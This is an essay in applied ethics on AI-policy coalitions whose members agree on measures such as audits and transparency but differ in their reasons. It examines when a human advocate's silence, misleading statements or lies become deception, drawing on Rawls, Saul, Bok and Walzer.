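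Rawls also answered the charge that setting aside deep questions shows indifference to the truth. In agreeing to shared principles, citizens neither assert nor deny any religious or philosophical doctrine, so each can go on believing that her own is true. Similarly, allies who jointly demand audits aren't denying that AI might kill everyone, so one who believes that it will can sign without going back on her belief.

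### A proposal for AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two researchers in AI policy, applied Sunstein's idea to their own field in 2021. They saw a loose split between people who worked on visible problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worked on the less certain effects of much more capable systems. They thought the two groups would have far more influence on policy if they worked together. They warned that political attention might not last, that others might get their own framing of AI accepted first, and that policymakers who watched the two groups quarrel might come to see them as rival lobbies rather than experts.

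They supported this with three historical cases. In 2003, a public feud between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned the field into a caricature and may have reduced its political influence. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards. Physicists and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

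Three chosen cases can't show that unity generally produces good policy, and the missile case fits the proposal less well than it first appears. According to Stix and Maas, the experts in that case succeeded partly by spreading a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, so they shared a good deal of theory as well as a demand. The case is good evidence for being concrete, but weaker evidence that allies can leave their deeper disagreements alone.

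Stix and Maas set two conditions for such an agreement. The disagreement must be intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because there isn't time to work through it, and the shared practical problem must be urgent. They suggested four areas where both groups might want the same policies:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
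- protection of public debate from AI-enabled disinformation
- protection of citizens from opaque systems that shape what they see and want

The last of these shows how the reasons can differ. People concerned with the near term object to companies that profit from surveillance and manipulation, while those concerned with the long term fear that one generation or party might use such tools to impose its values on everyone who comes after.

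States did not need a common philosophy of war to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. At a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Their agreement was not enough to secure a mandate for a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

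Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their idea. Such an agreement can be brittle, because allies who never examine their disagreement won't know where it will reappear. It is also a stopgap, and may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer a different policy. Relying on one assumes that AI policy is urgent and the underlying debate intractable, and others may deny both. Finally, they warned that sloppy drafting might lead two groups to believe they had agreed on a policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests, when they had agreed only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". This would be the worst outcome, because the apparent agreement would produce no policy and would discourage the groups from discussing their differences.

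Joint research might reduce the risk of ending the conversation too early. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) recommends handling the split through "critical bridging", which means working together on problems that both sides already face, rather than through confrontation, disengagement, or coexistence in separate compartments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* identifies some of these problems. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study the inner workings of models are both trying to see inside opaque systems, and both communities need reliable ways for people to supervise complex ones. People who work on the same problem are likely to find out where they disagree, which they may never do if they only sign the same text.

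### Whether a shared opponent is enough

In 2023 a writer who mainly worked on solar geoengineering argued for a much broader alliance between the ethics and safety camps, on the grounds that their scientific disagreement hardly matters to politics. Whether AI is a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without understanding them, or is close to superintelligence, the writer argued, a few powerful companies with little oversight are imposing risks on everybody else. The writer concluded that the remedy is therefore the same in both cases: slow or stop research on the most advanced systems, reduce the hype, and subject the companies to public scrutiny. The essay's suggested tools included controls on computing power, competition law, liability for harmful outputs and support for copyright suits. Maas advised on the essay but disagreed with parts of it.

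The essay is right that both camps have reason to object when a company can put the public at risk without answering to anyone, but it is much less convincing about remedies. Someone who fears concentrated power may want competition law to produce more AI companies, while someone who fears a race may prefer a few developers that a regulator can watch closely. A copyright settlement could pay the artists and let training continue at full speed. A person who thinks the systems are parrots has little reason to keep research halted once the companies stop discriminating and exaggerating, but that is when someone who fears superintelligence would most want the halt to continue. Gage described the factions using "accountability" in different ways, which suggests that this problem already exists.

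The essay's historical examples are of efforts to stop a technology. Small coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade, it notes, and others had constrained genetically modified crops in some regions. Opponents of a technology can all demand that it not go ahead, and they need to agree on very little else. A coalition that wants rules for a technology already in use has to choose among many possible rules, so its members' reasons begin to matter. Even a demand to stop can conceal disagreement. *Mind the Gap!* treats the broad support for the 2023 moratorium as a sign that the two communities converge, but Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signers who did not want the moratorium at all.

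### Agreeing on a measure and agreeing on a word

Allies could check whether they agree on a demand by separately reviewing the same draft bills and marking which ones would satisfy it. If they pick the same bills, they agree on a measure, and it is fair for their reasons to differ. If each picks a different bill and considers the others' choices irrelevant, they agree only on the demand's wording.

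Two groups of forecasters are a good example of the first kind. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who published *AI 2027* in April 2025, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, expect gradual change like that brought by earlier inventions. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side called the disagreement "paradigmatic", because they expect AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" is hard to find.

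Nevertheless, the two sides wrote an article together that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. It opens by setting out what each side expects, which makes their disagreement clear. Both sides then endorse several measures, including transparency from developers, independent audits, a government able to track what is happening in AI, and a rule against letting AI control critical systems on its own.

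A legislator could turn the part about audits into a bill requiring each large developer to let an independent auditor examine its models and training records and publish a report every year. Kokotajlo could read the report for signs that AI systems were taking over the company's research, while Narayanan could look for failures in everyday use. Both would recognize the bill as what they had asked for, so the legislator could correctly count both as supporters. If either man's forecast proved wrong, the other's reason for the audits would remain. This is very close to what Sunstein had in mind, and it does not seem to wrong anyone.

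The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026, contains agreements of both kinds. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) presented it as defining the movement's principles. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles under five themes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported more than 40 signatory organizations, and its summary of the declaration included clear labeling of AI bots and "trustworthy AIs that empower humans instead of replacing them".

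A priest, a union organizer and a safety researcher could read a bill on labeling and agree on whether it did what they had asked for. They would argue about details, such as whether a short automated reply needs a label, but they would be arguing about the same bill. A demand for "trustworthy" AI could mean a different law to each of them. The organizer might want a law that stops employers from replacing workers with software without their consent. The priest might want a ban on chatbots that pose as children's friends, and the researcher might want tests of whether a model deceives its developers. A legislature could pass any one of these and give the other two people nothing they had hoped for. If the allies don't realize how differently they understand the word, they have formed what Critch would call a conflationary alliance. Judging such a declaration fairly means judging each clause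 separately.

Agreeing on a word can still be honourable if the parties know its meaning is unsettled and have chosen somebody to settle it. That is the best defence of the legislators who wrote "feasible" into a statute, because the statute openly gave that job to a named agency. Rawls makes a related point about principles of justice. He says an agreement on them is "worthless" without further agreement on how to assess evidence and tell whether the principles are satisfied. The 2025 statement on superintelligence includes a condition about scientific agreement but doesn't settle how to tell whether it has been met. A declaration that asks for trustworthy AI also has no agency assigned to define "trustworthy". Whoever drafts the bill will decide what the word means, and a well-funded company may have more say in the drafting than the priest or the organizer.

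When allies support a measure for different reasons, those reasons will also matter again eventually. Suppose the audits go ahead and five years pass without a serious accident. Someone who expected AI to be a normal technology may conclude that yearly audits are more than it needs. Someone who expected a sudden acceleration may think the most dangerous period is just beginning and want monthly audits. Their agreement was enough for the legislature to start the audits, but it doesn't settle when to end them. Neither ally has cheated the other, as long as each knew from the start what the other expected.

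## When does leaving something unsaid become deception?

Ana, the witness who expects that nobody will ever control a superintelligence, might tell the committee only that AI companies should publish their safety test results. She sincerely thinks they should, but a committee member may conclude that published results would satisfy her, when she thinks they would do nothing about the main danger. The same silence can be ordinary discretion in one conversation and deception in another, so critics who would call Ana a liar and colleagues who would call her realistic are both judging too quickly.

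### Lying, misleading and withholding

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the four conditions of the most widely accepted definition of lying. A liar must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to somebody, and intend that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied by this definition, even though his statement was true.

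Philosophers have disputed each of the conditions. Some say that a lie must be false. Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, among others, deny that a liar must intend to deceive. A witness who fears the defendant may testify that he saw nothing, without wanting anyone to believe him. Carson counts this as a lie because the witness has guaranteed the truth of something he thinks false. For campaigners, the most important dispute is whether lying requires a statement. Mahon says it does, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie. Others define lying as any deliberate attempt to create a false belief, and on that view a person can lie by keeping quiet.

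Someone who misleads brings her listener to a false belief without saying anything false. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) wrote that she would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics", but that she could give people the same false idea by truthfully saying she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel. Saul's definition covers only deliberate cases, whereas Carson also speaks of misleading people by accident.

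The line between misleading and lying is blurred too. In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, Barber (2019) imagines a woman who wants people to think she is an orphan. She says her parents went to the top of their high-rise and jumped, but doesn't mention the trampoline on the roof. Nothing she says is false. But a child who says "I've finished" in a conversation about homework has said something false if the homework isn't done, even though he never used the word "homework". Barber accepts this distinction for the sake of argument, but suspects that no version of it is robust.

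Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* distinguishes two ways of not volunteering information, reticence and keeping a secret. A passenger chatting to a stranger on a plane is being reticent if she doesn't mention her salary or her inoperable tumor, because neither fact is relevant to the conversation and both people know that strangers don't usually share such things. If she doesn't tell her son about the tumor, she may be keeping a secret. In both cases, she deceives someone only if she intends them to believe something false. Sissela Bok, who wrote books on both lying and secrecy, thought that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Mahon thinks that secrets need one too, though a weaker one than lies do.

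The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a harsher view of silence. They held that we can deceive people by allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or even by leaving them without a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to the last claim by distinguishing ignorance from error. Having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from thinking it is Riga. Similarly, a committee member who has never wondered whether Ana wants a ban on superintelligence is merely ignorant of Ana's opinion. But if the member believes that Ana opposes a ban, and Ana notices the mistake and leaves it uncorrected because it is useful, Ana is much closer to deceiving her.

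### Whether misleading is better than lying

People who choose their words carefully often reassure themselves that they said nothing false. Kant discussed a man who puts his luggage outside his front door so that his neighbors will conclude he is leaving town. Kant thought this less objectionable than telling them he was leaving.

Saul disagrees, arguing in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that misleading is not morally preferable to lying when everything else is equal. In one case she discusses, a dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw the son in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. The doctor could say "He's fine", which is a lie, or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true. Many people feel that the second answer is better, but with either answer the doctor gives the woman the same false belief for the same reason.

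Barber reconstructs Saul's argument in two steps. The first is that if the difference between lying and misleading matters morally, it must be because the two differ in outcome, motive or method. The second is that when a lie and a misleading statement have the same outcome and motive, only the method differs, and that difference is morally trivial. Saul compares the choice between lying and misleading to the choice of weapon in an act of violence. We ask whether the attacker was defending herself, and we care much less whether she used a knife or her fists. Saul does make exceptions, such as testimony under oath, where lying can be worse than misleading.

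The claim about method is the weak point. Barber points out that someone who wants a neighbor's rarely used bicycle can ask for it or steal it. His motive and the result may be the same either way, but the method clearly matters, because theft abuses the practice of ownership. Lying may similarly abuse the practice of telling one another things. Barber thinks this is right but applies equally to false hints. He therefore draws the moral line at "dishonesty", which means expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by stating or insinuating it. Kant's traveler is trying to deceive his neighbors, but he isn't dishonest in this sense, because a suitcase on a doorstep doesn't express anything.

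Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, gives a more practical reply to Saul. Someone caught misleading loses credibility only in what she implies, while someone caught lying also loses it in what she asserts. In a television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked the former British Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes, and Howard filibustered each time. Viewers could see that he was trying to suggest the answer wasn't yes but wouldn't say no. Webber thinks this may even have increased their trust in his assertions. A community that depends on its members for information therefore has good reason to condemn liars more strongly than misleaders, because it can still question misleaders and rely on what they assert.

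Philosophers also disagree about whether lying is worse than misleading. In *Better lie!*, Rees (2014) argues that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means as well as her trust in what the speaker says. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler argues that liars, unlike misleaders, treat other speakers unfairly by breaking the convention of truthfulness that gives words their meaning. Viebahn objects that some lies aren't unfair in this way and that fairness isn't the only morally relevant difference between lying and misleading.

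Webber's reply is good when the listener can ask questions. A legislator can do what Paxman did, if she thinks to. A newspaper reader who has taken the wrong idea from an expert's careful sentence can't question the expert and probably won't suspect anything. Saul seems right that careful wording makes little difference towards that reader. But her argument is about people who have set out to deceive. A critic using it against silent campaigners must first show that they meant somebody to believe something false, or at least that their silence communicated something.

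### What a weak claim suggests

A speaker can communicate something by what she leaves out, because listeners infer more from a remark than its words state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice observed that people in a conversation usually cooperate, and he listed the maxims they follow when they do. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the conversation requires and no more, and the maxim of quality is to try to say what is true. If somebody says that Joan believes some of her students will fail, we gather that Joan doesn't expect all of them to fail, although the sentence doesn't rule that out. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature.

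The committee member can reason about Ana in the same way. Ana has said that powerful AI could cause serious accidents. She came to explain how dangerous AI is, and saying that it will probably kill everyone would be far more informative. If she believed that and had good grounds for it, she would have said so. So she either doesn't believe it or doesn't have good grounds for it.

This shows only that Ana isn't in a position to make the stronger claim. The two maxims can conflict, and a careful speaker who lacks the evidence to say more will say less than her listeners would like. To conclude that Ana thinks extinction is unlikely, the member must also assume that she has made up her mind about it. Most people readily assume this about an expert, so an expert's weak claim reassures them even if she didn't intend it to.

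A speaker can easily cancel an implicature. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on gas, and a passer-by tells him there is a station around the corner. This implies that the station is open, unless she adds that she doesn't know whether it is. Ana could likewise say that she has larger fears about AI but will talk only about accidents today. Cohen (2008), in notes on Grice, distinguishes quietly violating a maxim from opting out of it. If Ana opts out openly, the member knows there is something she hasn't been told and can ask about it.

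Omitting a claim from a joint statement implies almost nothing about what any particular signer believes, even without a disclaimer. Readers know that every signer had to accept the text, so they can suppose the claim is missing because some of the other signers would have refused it.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose the member initially thinks it equally likely that Ana does or doesn't expect extinction. She also assumes that a witness who expected it would mention it in a long testimony four times out of five, and that a witness who didn't expect it would never claim to. Ana testifies at length and doesn't mention it. The probability that she expects extinction falls to

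(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

or about 17%. Now suppose that the member has only seen Ana's name under a sentence that hundreds of people signed, and that the organizers would have left extinction out whatever Ana thought. The two possibilities then predict the omission equally well, and the probability stays at 50%.

The cancellation is only partial. If Ana drafted the statement herself, readers can infer more from its omissions about her views than about the other signers' views. The cancellation also depends on readers realizing that the text was a compromise, which a headline such as "Experts call for AI safety tests" doesn't make clear. And it applies only to the text, not to interviews. When a journalist asks Ana why she signed, she is speaking for herself, and the journalist will naturally take a mild answer as her whole opinion.

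### The charge of lying by silence

Many people in AI safety speak mildly, and in 2023 two of their allies, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, publicly accused them of lying. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they described a line of reasoning they had met in too many conversations about pausing AI. The speaker thinks it would be great if progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can) stopped, but that this is infeasible and that asking for it would make people take her less seriously. She therefore asks for something feasible and is "tactical" about what she says, while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever the intention.

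Leahy and Alfour's main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities would require it to add safeguards, or to stop, before building more powerful models. They complained that many safety people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they expressed their private belief that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted the policies, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour wrote that Dario Amodei of Anthropic used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. When they then asked people to support a halt, those people told them that most of the safety community disagreed.

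If this is accurate, every expert who wanted a halt but didn't say so did harm by making the next one who spoke up look more eccentric. But Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations, and they quoted the justifications they had heard without naming the speakers or giving numbers. Readers can't tell how many of these people wanted a halt and how many had only agreed, out of politeness, that slower progress would be better.

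More companies later adopted such policies, but the policies have proved easy to change. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. This supports Leahy and Alfour's doubts about whether the policies can restrain AI companies. But it doesn't show that the people who endorsed them in 2023 were hiding anything, since they could have sincerely supported a measure that later proved weak.

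The most direct objection came from a reader who said the post stretched the word "lie", which people don't normally use for hiding a belief unless they add "by omission". The reader thought the post would have been much better if it had said "mislead" or "act coyly about true beliefs", because calling the behavior lying forces the other side to argue about a loaded word before anyone has discussed whether the behavior is wrong. Another reader complained that this objection was about style and let people avoid the substance.

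*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up reply by one of the two authors, uses "lie" for any communication of "anti-information", meaning information that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that this includes accidental lies, and that an honest person who repeats a dishonest group's arguments can lie consistently without realizing it. He wants a practical way to decide whom to listen to, and for that purpose a speaker's inner honesty matters less than whether people who believe her end up mistaken.

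That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but "liar" is a poor name for it. Most people hear the word as an accusation about intention, and he applies it to some people who had no bad intention. In his sense, an engineer who honestly overestimates the safety of her company's models would be a liar, and so would Ana if she spoke carefully and her listeners predictably misunderstood her. But showing that "liar" is the wrong word wouldn't clear the campaigners. If Saul is right, a person who deliberately misleads gets no moral credit for avoiding a lie, and it is worrying when someone's reasons for choosing her words are described as "tactical".

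The same reader's second objection is stronger. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This isn't even slightly dishonest, unless she denies elsewhere that she wants $20. Similarly, a person could believe that a perfect society would pause AI and still think that responsible scaling policies are worth supporting in ours.

The comparison holds for the demand itself, because asking for something doesn't imply that it would be enough. But it is persuasive partly because everybody knows how wage campaigns go. A legislator who hears a union ask for $15 won't be shocked when it returns for $20. In 2023 few legislators knew that some supporters of responsible scaling policies would have preferred to stop scaling altogether, so the same kind of request could leave them with a false belief. The phrase "pragmatic middle ground" also suggests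 that the speaker considers the middle sensible, so someone who privately thinks that all scaling is reckless would mislead people by using it.

### A signer and a lobbyist

Someone who signs a minimal statement deceives nobody if she believes it and means by it what readers will take it to mean. She can leave out her other opinions because, by convention, a signature endorses only the text above it. Thomas Nagel, whom Mahon quotes, says that reticence isn't dishonest because the conventions that govern it "are generally known". The signer's defence therefore depends on readers knowing the convention. If she discovers that a particular reader is treating her signature as a complete account of her views, she can no longer rely on the convention with that reader.

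Ana's position is more delicate when she lobbies for a transparency bill but wants a halt. Legislators expect a lobbyist to argue for her bill, not to recite everything she believes. She can say that the bill would let the public see what companies know about their models, that she supports it, and that it improves on current law. All of this is true, and none of it suggests that the bill would be enough. She would mislead legislators if she called it "a balanced answer to the risks of AI", and she would be lying if she said it was all she wanted.

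How much the legislator relies on Ana also matters. Suppose he is reluctant to regulate but tells her that he will vote for the bill because it will settle the issue for ten years. He is about to take a political risk because of a belief about what Ana's side wants, and she knows the belief is false. She didn't create it, but if she thanks him and leaves, she is accepting a vote that he is giving her by mistake. To correct him, she only has to say that her group will probably ask for more, without describing her fears about extinction.

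An advocate has a heavier duty to disclose what she believes when someone consults her as an expert. Carson argues in *Lying and Deception* that withholding information can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. Mahon, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, wasn't sure that this is deception, because the adviser may have failed in her duty without intending the client to believe anything false. Either way, the client pays too much tax and she has wronged him. A scientist whom a committee invites to explain how dangerous AI is resembles the tax adviser much more closely than a lobbyist does. If she expects extinction and talks only about accidents, she has left out the most important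 thing the committee asked her for, even if she didn't mean to mislead anyone.

### A direct question

Now suppose the legislator asks Ana whether she thinks the transparency bill would make AI safe. His question makes her opinion relevant to the conversation, so if she withholds it, she can no longer claim that she was merely being reticent.

If she says yes, she is lying. If she says that transparency has made aircraft much safer, she has said nothing false, but she is acting like Mary in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Her answer misleads John because he assumes she is replying to what he asked. According to another entry in the encyclopedia, courts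 typically require witnesses to answer questions directly, which leaves less room for such replies.

Ana has two honest choices. She can tell the legislator that she doesn't think the bill would be nearly enough, that she would prefer a halt, and that she still wants his vote. Or she can decline to answer, perhaps by saying that her organization has asked her to discuss only the bill. He may well guess what this means, but he will know that she hasn't answered. She has no general duty to reveal every belief to everyone who asks, and she wouldn't owe a journalist an answer about her religion. The legislator's question is different because he is relying on her advice to decide whether to support a safety bill.

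Legislators can therefore easily learn what a coalition leaves out of its shared claim by asking direct, specific questions. "Are you worried about AI?" would get the same answer from Ana and from Cleo, who expects ordinary engineering to make AI safe. "If this bill passes, what will you ask for next?" would get different answers. *On Lies and Liars* similarly recommends moving conversations into public and asking increasingly simple and concrete questions. It also warns against people who explain privately why they can't say something in public, since each listener feels that he alone is getting the truth. If Ana tells her donors in confidence that the transparency bill is a stepping stone to a ban, and tells the legislator in confidence that the donors are extremists she has to humor, both have reason to feel flattered, but at least one of them has been deceived.

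### One company and two audiences

In 2026 a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence made a similar accusation against Anthropic. The company's post "When AI builds itself" had warned that AI systems that improve other AI systems could increase the risk of humans losing control. It argued that everyone would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". News outlets around the world reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. Anderson Cooper of CNN then asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Clark began by saying that the company had built amazingly powerful technology, and added, "We're going to keep building it."

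The campaigners argued that the company is deliberately vague about risk so that worried employees, officials and voters will think it shares their concern, while investors hear that it will keep building as fast as it can. They said that OpenAI does the same. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulating AI was important, and by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's lead over China.

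The statements don't contradict each other. Somebody can want the world to be able to pause and also intend to keep building until it does, just as a driver can want working brakes without wanting to stop. The campaigners also quoted Clark selectively. A reader who checked the interview pointed out that Clark went on to talk about easing off the accelerator, and that his answer about the technology's dangers ended with loss of control, the subject the campaigners said he had avoided. Both the post and the interview were public, so anyone who saw one could look up the other, which makes the case quite different from Ana's two confidences. In Altman's case, the two statements were about two years apart, and he may have changed his mind. To show that OpenAI was deceiving anyone, a critic would need evidence that it held the second view while expressing the first.

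Many journalists wrongly took Anthropic's post as a call for a pause, but Clark bluntly corrected this for anyone watching when Cooper asked him directly. On this evidence, the charge of deception is weak. The complaint that the company committed to very little is better founded. According to the reader who had checked the interview, the post's firmest promise was to organize discussions about coordination and publish the results. It did not include a pledge to slow down, as some people had thought.

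A company still deserves closer questioning than a lobbyist like Ana. It knows things about its own models that outsiders can't find out, so the public depends on it much as the client depends on the tax adviser. It may also profit when people misunderstand it. Officials who think a company is eager to slow down may regulate it less, and investors who think it doesn't mean what it says about slowing down may give it more money. Leahy and Alfour call it "lying for personal gain" when somebody says things mainly to mislead people about what she believes, in order to gain influence or power. Profiting from a misunderstanding doesn't prove that a company intended it, since honest companies profit from their reputations too, but it does give the company a reason not to correct the mistake. A legislator could ask the company to say, in a single public document addressed to both investors and regulators,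 under what conditions it would stop training a more powerful model. If it has been telling both audiences the same thing, it should be able to answer without disappointing either.

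## Do very high stakes justify misleading people?

Most people think that some deceptions are right, such as sending a murderer the wrong way when he asks where his victim went. An advocate who expects AI to kill everyone may think her own case is similar, because a few misleading sentences to a committee seem trivial compared with eight billion lives. Some scholars of lying would sympathize with her. Martin, in *Telling Lies for a Better World*, reports that many revisionist studies treat both lies and truth as tools that people should use for human benefit.

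### The argument from stakes

The case for misleading people about AI has four premises:

1. Without new rules, AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe that preventing it is worth a great deal.
2. A misleading message would lower the probability of catastrophe more than an honest one would.
3. Misleading people would do little harm by comparison.
4. The right act is the one with the best expected consequences.

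Suppose that Ana, the witness who privately wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, tells a committee that she wants only a testing law. She thinks saying this will lower the probability of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 800,000 lives, not counting future generations. Any harm she could do to one committee's trust seems much smaller.

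The same arithmetic would allow her to forge test results or blackmail the committee's chair, provided she thought it would help. A defender can answer that such crimes usually backfire, but so can misleading testimony. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ana's deception lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and a 40% chance that somebody exposes her and the backlash raises it by 0.02. The expected change is

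0.6 × (−0.01) + 0.4 × 0.02 = +0.002 percentage points,

or 160,000 expected deaths. High stakes make it more important for Ana to know whether her deception would help or hurt, but they don't tell her which. Whether vague or misleading campaigns do win lasting support is a separate question of fact.

Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held that lying is wrong whatever the consequences, so they would have rejected the last premise. Most of the objections below are more moderate, and some come from people who accept that deception can occasionally be right.

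### Would the people she deceives agree?

Sissela Bok's book *Lying* (1978) challenges the premise that deceiving people does little harm. Fullinwider paraphrases her argument in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. If nobody could rely on what others said, we would have to find out everything for ourselves, and couldn't even learn from textbooks. Everyone therefore benefits when most people tell the truth. The liar shares this benefit and also gains from her lies, which work only if other people are usually honest. She is a free rider, and unless she can explain why she deserves an exemption, fairness requires her to be honest too. This appeal to fairness also challenges the premise that only consequences matter, since free riding is unfair even when one free rider does no measurable damage.

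Bok allows some lies, if they pass what she calls a test of publicity. Anyone tempted to lie should ask whether there is a truthful alternative, what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect the general practice of honesty. They should then ask whether reasonable people who knew the reasons for the lie would accept them. Liars easily convince themselves, so where possible they should consult real people, including "persons of all allegiances". They needn't warn the person they are about to deceive, just as the public can approve of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are.

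Bok designed the test for lies, but it works equally well for misleading silence, because in either case the person left with a false belief can judge the reasons for it. If Ana keeps the instructions for misusing a model out of her testimony, she passes easily. She can tell the committee that she is leaving them out, and most people will be glad. She would have a much harder time defending letting a member believe that a testing law would satisfy her. Her reason is that he would have voted no if he had known what she wanted, and he is unlikely to find that a good reason for not telling him. She also had a truthful alternative, which was to support the bill and say she would later ask for more.

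Ana might reply that the member would rather be misled than die. No doubt he would, but her reply assumes that her forecast is correct and that the deception will work. Cleo, who expects ordinary engineering to make AI safe, would say that Ana had tricked a legislature because of a mistaken forecast. Any fair sample of the public includes people like Cleo, so to pass the test Ana would have to persuade some of them that her forecast is correct, or at least that it justified her silence.

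Bok also discusses a recruiter who invented unflattering rumors about job candidates to see how their referees reacted. The recruiter was proud of this method and never imagined somebody using it on her. Ana can imagine somebody using her own reasoning to mislead her. A lobbyist who believes that superintelligence will soon cure most diseases may count each year of delay as tens of millions of deaths, since about 60 million people die every year. By Ana's reasoning, he could hide evidence that AI is dangerous. If this would outrage her, she needs some way to distinguish the two cases other than that she is right and he is wrong.

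### Dirty hands

The political theorist Michael Walzer thought that a leader must sometimes do wrong to avoid something worse, and that he is guilty when he does. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Sartre. In one of his examples, a principled candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Some supporters back the candidate because they believe he would never make such a deal. Walzer thinks he should make the deal and believe himself guilty afterwards.

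So Walzer could accept everything Ana says about the danger and the effects of her message, and still deny that this makes her innocent. He distinguishes a justification, which denies any fault, from an excuse, which admits one. Ana might be entitled to tell the committee member that she had to mislead him, but not that he has nothing to complain about.

Critics find it contradictory to call one act both right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that the philosopher Kai Nielsen held that someone who chooses the lesser of two evils has simply done the right thing, and that she may feel guilty without being guilty. An absolutist would avoid the contradiction by telling her never to commit such an act. Walzer's view better fits what most of us expect afterwards. When the member finds out, Ana seems to owe him an explanation and an apology,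 even if the law has turned out well. Nielsen could recommend an apology because it repairs trust, but then Ana would be apologizing for something she didn't think was wrong.

Walzer later made his permission much narrower. By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed dirty hands only when a community faced something like "communal death". He thought the early Allied bombing of German cities met this standard because a Nazi victory was a real prospect, and that the later bombing did not. Ana may think this exception covers her, since extinction would certainly be communal death. But her emergency is a forecast that some of her allies reject, whereas people of almost every opinion could see the German army. Even if the forecast is right, she would still have to show that misleading this committee was necessary.

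Ana's position also differs from a politician's. An elected leader's office makes him responsible for what happens to other people, and Walzer notes that politicians often say they therefore have no right to keep their hands clean. He doubts that this is as true of the rest of us. Ana has no such office, and voters who dislike what she did can't remove her.

Walzer wants people with dirty hands to accept punishment for what they did, much as protesters who break the law may. He distrusts the leader who suffers only in private, since "he himself fixes the price he pays". No court is likely to try Ana for a misleading answer. After the vote, she could accept a penalty voluntarily by publishing what she had concealed, accepting that the committee might never invite her back. If she would never do this, she probably doesn't think she has wronged anybody, and she can't use Walzer to defend herself.

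### Ten groups and one mistake

So far Ana has been the only person deciding. Suppose instead that ten campaign groups separately consider the same misleading message, which would in fact do more harm than good. Each group is careful and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging the deception worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

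If one exposed deception is enough to discredit all ten, they have about a 65% chance of a bad outcome, even though each had a 90% chance of judging correctly. This challenges the premise that the misleading message would lower the risk. Some misleading messages might, but a movement whose members each act on their own judgment will also send harmful ones.

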